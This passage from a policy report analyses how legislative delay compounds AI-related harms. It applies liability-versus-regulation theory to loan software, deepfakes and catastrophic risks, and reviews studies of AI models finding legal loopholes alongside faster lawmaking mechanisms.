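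Suppose that on the day of a court ruling a technology does harm at a rate of one unit a year. Exposure, meaning the number of uses that could hurt someone, doubles every *d* years, so after *t* years the rate is 2^(t/d). Adding up the harm over a response delay of *T* years gives:

harm = (d ÷ 0.693) × (2^(T/d) − 1)

The number 0.693 is the natural logarithm of 2. The first factor doesn't depend on the delay, so for a given doubling time the harm is proportional to 2^(T/d) − 1.

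The table compares a delay of 2.5 years, roughly the median when Congress corrects what it sees as a court's mistake, with a delay of 4.64 years, the median for all overrides. One unit of harm is the amount that would occur in a year at the rate on the day of the ruling.

| Exposure | Harm after 2.5 years | Harm after 4.64 years | Longer delay compared with shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays the same | 2.5 | 4.6 | 1.9 times |
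| Doubles every two years | 4.0 | 11.5 | 2.9 times |
| Doubles every year | 6.7 | 34.5 | 5.1 times |
| Doubles every six months | 22 | 448 | 20 times |

ChatGPT grew at a rate within this range for about two years. OpenAI reported 100 million weekly users in November 2023 and 800 million in October 2025, which is one doubling about every eight months. At that pace, the longer delay leads to about eleven times as much harm as the shorter one.

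Most uses of ChatGPT harm nobody, so counts of harmful material are a better guide to how fast AI harms grow. The figures MultiState cites for deepfake uploads imply a doubling in about a year. Two other counts rose faster than anything in the table. The Internet Watch Foundation's count of AI-made abuse videos doubled about eight times in a year, and recorded deepfake crimes in South Korea rose more than sixfold in 2024, then much more slowly.

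The Korean figures illustrate why steady growth is the formula's weakest assumption. Three more doublings would give ChatGPT 6.4 billion weekly users, most of the people alive. If exposure instead follows an S-shaped curve, with a ceiling of ten times its level on the day of the ruling, the longer delay does less harm relative to the shorter one. When exposure initially doubles about every year, the longer delay causes 3.2 times as much harm, compared with 5.1 times under steady growth. When it initially doubles about every six months, the ratio falls from 20 to 2.9. But in that case exposure reaches nearly 80 percent of its ceiling within two and a half years, so even a fairly quick Congress would act after most of the spread.

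The formula also holds the harm per use constant. Better safeguards or more careful users could reduce it, and more capable models could increase it. If exposure doubles every year but the harm per use halves every two years, total harm doubles every two years, and the longer delay does 2.9 times the damage of the shorter one. If the harm per use instead doubles every two years, the longer delay does about ten times the damage.

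A third assumption is that only the patch restrains the harm, though companies, older laws and other governments may restrain it too. X restricted Grok's image editing within weeks, long before the EU's ban. But a patch doesn't stop all the harm on the day it passes. The EU postponed the AI Act's main duties for high-risk systems from 24 months after the Act became law to 40. If exposure to those systems doubles every year, the postponement triples the harm that builds up before the duties apply.

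Using a typical delay also understates the average harm. If legislators close one gap after 1 year and another after 8.28 years, the average delay is 4.64 years. But if exposure doubles every year, their average harm is more than six times that of a gap lasting 4.64 years. Most rulings also never lead to a legislative fix.

Time in court matters just as much, because a later ruling means a higher rate of harm when the legislature's response delay begins. If exposure doubles every year, three extra years of litigation multiply all later harm by eight. *Mobley v. Workday* has already taken more than three years without a decision on whether the software discriminates.

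### When rules have to come first

Harm that builds up quickly is less worrying if the people causing it expect to pay for it later. They then have a reason to be careful before any legislator acts. Shavell (1983), in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, set out four considerations that decide whether liability is enough or whether the government should set safety rules in advance:

- whether the government or the people running the activity know more about its risks
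- whether those people could pay for all the harm they might do
- how likely they are to escape a lawsuit
- what each system costs to run

Liability works best when the people running an activity know its risks, can pay damages and expect victims to sue. It also saves money, because people need courts only when something goes wrong.

Liability deters a company less when the company could not pay for all the harm it might cause. Suppose a company can spend $3 million on a safeguard that removes a 1 percent chance of causing $1 billion in harm. The safeguard is worth buying because it prevents $10 million of harm on average. But if the company has only $100 million, that is the most it can lose, so the safeguard saves it just $1 million on average and the company will not buy it.

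A rich company may skip the safeguard too if its victims are unlikely to sue. If it has one chance in five of having to pay, the safeguard costs $3 million and saves it only $2 million on average. Courts could fix that by multiplying the damages by five, but a larger award has no effect on a company that can't pay the original one. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) analyzes injurers who can't pay, whom lawyers call "judgment proof".

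Compulsory insurance is a partial remedy. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) explains that if an insurer prices the risk correctly, the company pays for expected harm in advance through its premiums. The government has to require the insurance because a company has no reason to insure against losses it would never have to cover. Studies of environmental damage have found strong evidence that companies with few assets take less care, and that insurance mandates can help.

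Shavell (1984), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, concluded that combining liability with regulation is generally better than relying on one, because regulators know too little about particular risks and liability deters less when injurers can escape suit or can't pay.

#### A harm that money can repair

Liability works well when a bank's software wrongly refuses someone a loan. The bank and its supplier know far more about the software than legislators do, the customer can still get a loan later, and the bank has the money to compensate them for the delay. But customers may never learn that software turned them down. Colorado's new law will require banks to tell them, a modest advance rule that makes later lawsuits possible.

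Sexual deepfakes are different, even though the sums involved are small. The person who made the image may be a teenager without savings or a stranger nobody can identify, and compensation cannot remove every copy. Under Shavell's criteria, sexual deepfakes warrant criminal penalties and duties on platforms, which is roughly what legislatures chose.

#### A harm spread thinly over many people

Chatbots may gradually change what people believe and whom they trust. *Generative AI as Digital Media* (Abiri, 2025) treats them as the next step after search engines and social media, with the same tendency to sideline local institutions and sort people into echo chambers. No single user loses enough to justify a lawsuit, and nobody could trace a particular false belief to a particular product. The companies could afford to pay damages, but the chance that anyone makes them is close to zero.

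That favors rules in advance, though the government doesn't know how large the harm is either. Abiri finds laws such as the EU's AI Act poorly suited to the problem because they focus on measurable risks. He proposes changes to companies' immunity for harmful content, more competition, duties to protect users' interests in their data, and a role for local groups in moderating content. He also warns that waiting to react left search engines and social media unregulated for decades. The long life of section 230 supports his point about delay, but it is weaker evidence that legislators would have written good rules in 1996 if they had tried.

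#### A harm too large for anyone to pay

Suppose an AI system helps someone disable a country's power grid. The developer knows more about the system than the government does, which would ordinarily be a reason to rely on liability. But the damage could exceed everything the developer and its insurers own, so the threat of paying for it afterwards is too weak a deterrent.

Here the growth formula applies to the chance of a disaster, because that is what accumulates beforehand. If that chance starts at 0.1 percent a year and doubles annually, the total chance is about 0.7 percent over 2.5 years and 3.4 percent over 4.64 years. These numbers are only illustrative, because nobody can measure the starting chance. Waiting for a ruling makes no sense here, because the ruling would come after the disaster.

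*Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026) sorts risks by how complex they are and how quickly someone has to respond. Private insurers can handle simple risks with identifiable victims, and some are already testing policies for chatbot errors. For nuclear accidents, governments have to back the insurers. Sudden, complex crises that cross borders require several governments to act together, and no country's courts could deal with the consequences alone.

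Tran does not think advance rules are enough either, because nobody can foresee everything AI systems will do once people use them. She wants more attention to compensation, such as liability without proof of fault and shared funds for victims, but expects rivalry between countries to make an international scheme hard to agree on. Governments therefore have to act before the largest harms occur, with poor information. Giving officials or independent evaluators access to AI companies, as one bill before Congress would, could improve that information.

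### The case against hurrying

Dickinson (2026) argues in *Law Proofing the Future* that legislators usually do best by passing no laws specific to a new technology. Courts can apply old rules on fraud, negligence, defamation and defective products to tools nobody imagined when judges developed those rules.

Existing defamation law can apply to chatbots because a publisher's liability has never required that a person wrote the words. In 1983 a Georgia court allowed a libel claim against a telephone company that had misprinted a repair shop's slogan in its directory. By the same reasoning, an AI developer is liable for a false statement that results from defective design, or that the developer keeps publishing after learning it is false. When nobody can tell why a self-driving car swerved, courts could hold the manufacturer liable without proof of fault, or presume that it was careless unless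 it proves otherwise.

Dickinson also argues that early statutes do damage because legislators can't know how a technology will develop, the largest companies influence the drafting, and officials enforce the result selectively. In 1901 Minnesota required licensed elevator attendants, but only in cities of more than 50,000 people. Dickinson notes that the small network Bluesky left Mississippi after the state required social media sites to check ages, while bigger competitors could afford to comply.

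The main example is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986. Congress wrote it to stop hackers from breaking into sensitive systems, then extended it in 1996 to almost any computer connected to the internet. Once most office workers used such computers, employers could sue staff for breaking computer-use policies, and prosecutors could threaten people with prison for minor misconduct. Courts disagreed about how far the law reached until the Supreme Court decided *Van Buren* in 2021.

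The American act is good evidence that a legislative mistake can last for decades, but weaker evidence for Dickinson's remedy of keeping laws general. The act caused trouble because its description of the forbidden conduct, "exceeding authorized access," was too general. Britain's hacking law, which leaves "computer" undefined but has more specific offenses, has aged better. Legislators seem to do better when they describe the technology loosely and the conduct precisely.

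The AI suits support the claim about existing law for civil cases, since judges let those against Character Technologies and Workday go ahead under old rules. Judges can extend negligence to a new machine, but in criminal cases they can't convict someone under a statute that doesn't cover what the person did, which is why the photographers, the Prestel hackers and David LaMacchia went free. Even in civil cases, courts need years to adapt old rules, and exposure keeps growing in the meantime.

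#### What the pacing problem implies

Legal scholars call the gap between fast technology and slow lawmaking the pacing problem. Dickinson cites it to argue against technology-specific rules, which may be out of date before they take effect, though people often cite it as a reason to act early. Agencies are slow as well. In 1992, Thomas McGarity described how layers of required analysis and the threat of lawsuits had made federal rulemaking rigid, a process scholars call ossification. Fenwick, Kaal and Vermeulen describe lawmakers as caught between acting without enough facts and not acting at all.

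Slow lawmaking is a reason both to regulate early and to wait, since a legislature that takes five years to close a gap will probably take as long to repair a bad law. The jukebox exemption in copyright law lasted 67 years. The choice should depend on which mistake is less harmful. An unnecessary disclosure rule for banks wastes money until someone repeals it, as do most unnecessary rules that only require a company to test or report. If a rule on a catastrophic risk is missing, there may be no chance to add one later. Dickinson's preference for letting innovation proceed until it demonstrably causes harm is reasonable only if the harm can be repaired.

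Kołacz, Quintavalla and Yalnazov, in *Who Should Regulate Disruptive Technology?*, reach a similar division by asking who can get information more cheaply. Courts learn facts at no cost because the parties to a lawsuit supply them, but they are bad at commissioning research. A smoker suing for £50,000 will not pay £100,000 for a study of cigarette prices and cancer, however useful to everyone else, whereas a parliament can order one.

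They therefore leave technologies with familiar dangers to the courts. Car crashes are familiar, so the only unknown about self-driving cars is how often they will crash. Where nobody can list the possible harms, as with 3D printing, the question is how much uncertainty people will accept, and elected legislators are better placed to decide that. By this test, courts should mostly handle hiring software, and legislatures should mostly handle general-purpose AI models. But the argument assumes that lawsuits bring out the facts, and companies can prevent that by settling, as Character Technologies did.

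Early rules can also help an industry. Schwartzstein and Shleifer argue that when an innovation benefits society more than it benefits the innovator, it can make sense to set safety standards in advance and let companies that meet them face smaller penalties, or none, if something goes wrong. The standards reduce the fear of lawsuits that might otherwise keep a useful product off the market. American aviation followed a similar path. Flying was almost unregulated for 23 years after the Wright brothers' first flight. Industry leaders pressed for the safety law of 1926 because frequent accidents were frightening off customers.

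### Using AI to find loopholes

AI could also expose gaps faster, which would make a slow response more costly. Sadler and Sherburn (2025), in *Legal Zero-Days*, study one extreme kind of flaw and name it after the software flaws that attackers find before the maker does. They define a legal zero-day by five conditions:

1. Someone discovers something new about how a law works, or how several laws interact.
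2. The discovery has immediate effects, without a lawsuit or an official decision.
3. It comes from outside the legal system, so a disruptive new statute doesn't count.
4. It seriously disrupts government or some other function of society.
5. It takes weeks or months to fix.

One example is Australia's citizenship crisis of 2017. The constitution had barred dual citizens from parliament since 1901, but several members turned out to hold a second citizenship, often without knowing it. The deputy prime minister lost his seat, and the disruption lasted about 18 months. Most of the gaps in this report would not count as the same kind of case, since they came to light through a prosecution or a lawsuit.

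Sadler and Sherburn asked lawyers to plant such flaws in real legislation to test whether AI models could find them. For each puzzle, a lawyer changed a clause that much of an act depended on, in a way that looked harmless. In one puzzle, the new definitions still matched the ordinary meaning of the words but did not cover conduct that should have been illegal. Each puzzle took 3 to 10 hours to write. The models received the original and altered acts, shortened to fit, and had to identify the serious defect and explain why it mattered.

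The best of six models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, found the planted flaw 10 percent of the time, and the worst, o4-mini, under 2 percent. The margin of error on the top score was 13.5 percentage points, too large to rank the models reliably. The researchers expected lawyers to do much better but gave no human scores. Each puzzle also had only one accepted answer, while a real legal system may contain many flaws, so finding any usable one is easier.

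All six models date from the first half of 2025, and much stronger ones have appeared since. The 10 percent is a starting point for measuring progress but a poor guide to what current models can do.

Drafters could use the same ability to check a bill before it passes. The test gave the models the role of reviewers for the office that drafts Australia's federal legislation. *Can AI Expose Tax Loopholes?* (Fratrič, Holzenberger and Restrepo Amariles, 2025) presents a prototype that works differently. A language model helps users translate legal provisions into formal rules, and a search program tries thousands of ways an imaginary multinational could set up subsidiaries and license a patent among them.

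The arrangements compared all do the same business, so a well-designed tax code should leave the company with about the same profit under each. Sharp jumps in profit between them point to a loophole. The most profitable group relied heavily on two provisions of Dutch tax law that are part of a well-known scheme called the "Double Irish with a Dutch Sandwich", which companies used from about 2000 to 2020. The prototype rediscovered a scheme its designers already knew about, using provisions they had selected, so this result is not yet evidence that the method finds new loopholes.

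Checks like these could catch drafting errors such as the Take It Down Act's failure to mention digital forgeries in its removal rules. They can't help with technology that doesn't exist when the bill passes, and they will also help tax advisers find the same loopholes as drafters.

### Faster routes than an ordinary statute

#### Agency rules

An agency with the right powers can act in weeks. On May 6, 2010, American share prices collapsed and recovered within minutes, partly because of automated trading. Five weeks later the Securities and Exchange Commission approved rules that paused trading in a major company's shares if the price moved 10 percent in five minutes. The commission approved the rules as a six-month trial so that it could adjust them.

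Since the Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), an agency can no longer expect courts to defer to it when it stretches an old law to cover AI. But the Court accepted that Congress may give an agency discretion, for example by letting it define a term or by using a flexible word such as "reasonable", and judges then check that the agency stayed within its limits. *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022) also requires clear authorization from Congress for agency decisions of major economic and political importance, so broad rules on AI models would probably need a new statute.

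#### Powers granted in advance

Congress can pass a statute that lets officials act against new harms before it knows what those harms will be. The best precedent is in drug law. Chemists used to escape prosecution by slightly altering a banned drug, so in 1984 Congress let the Attorney General temporarily ban a new substance to avoid an imminent danger to public safety. The ban can begin about a month after public notice and now lasts up to three years. The Supreme Court upheld the law in *Touby v. United States* (1991), even though it lets an official decide what is a crime.

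A similar power over AI would be harder to define, because a chemical formula is much more precise than a description of what a model can do. It would also face First Amendment limits wherever the harm comes from words or pictures. The EU's AI Act gave the European Commission the narrower power to add new uses to the high-risk list. Adding a banned practice takes a full amendment, so the ban on nudification apps had to go through the European Parliament.

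#### Guaranteed votes after a ruling

The Congressional Review Act of 1996 gives Congress a fast track for canceling recent agency rules, with a simple-majority vote in the Senate and no filibuster. Congress used it once before 2017 and sixteen times in 2017 and 2018, when Republicans controlled both chambers and the presidency. In 2022 Senator Sheldon Whitehouse, a Democrat, proposed a similar process for Supreme Court rulings, but it did not pass.

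Another version would let the Court certify that a statute doesn't cover some harmful conduct, and both chambers would then have to vote on a reply within a fixed time. Congress is already far more likely to correct a ruling when the justices invite it to. In the earlier example of a gridlock interval, a ruling at 45 survived because one actor at 40 could block any change. If that actor is the senator whose vote is needed to end a filibuster, and the chamber's middle member is at 52, a simple-majority vote lets the policy move.

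A fast track would still need a bill for Congress to vote on. A one-line bill can restore the old reading of a law that a court has narrowed, but when a new technology falls outside every law, somebody has to draft a new rule. Britain's Law Commission needed 18 months to do that after the Prestel ruling. A fast track would also miss gaps that only lower courts have exposed, and it would not remove the president's veto.

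#### Laws that expire

A sunset clause, which ends a law on a set date unless legislators renew it, answers part of Dickinson's objection because Congress can act early without needing a majority later to remove a mistake. The government has combined expiry dates with delegated powers in drug law. It temporarily banned a whole family of fentanyl-like drugs in 2018, and Congress extended the ban several times before making it permanent in 2025.

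But an expiry date also means that gridlock can end a law legislators want to keep. A 2015 act that protects companies when they share information about cyberattacks had support from both parties, but it lapsed at the end of September 2025 because Congress was deadlocked over the budget. Congress revived it six weeks later, but only temporarily. Legislators could avoid this by requiring a review on a set date and leaving the law in force unless they vote to end it, but a bad law would then be harder to repeal.
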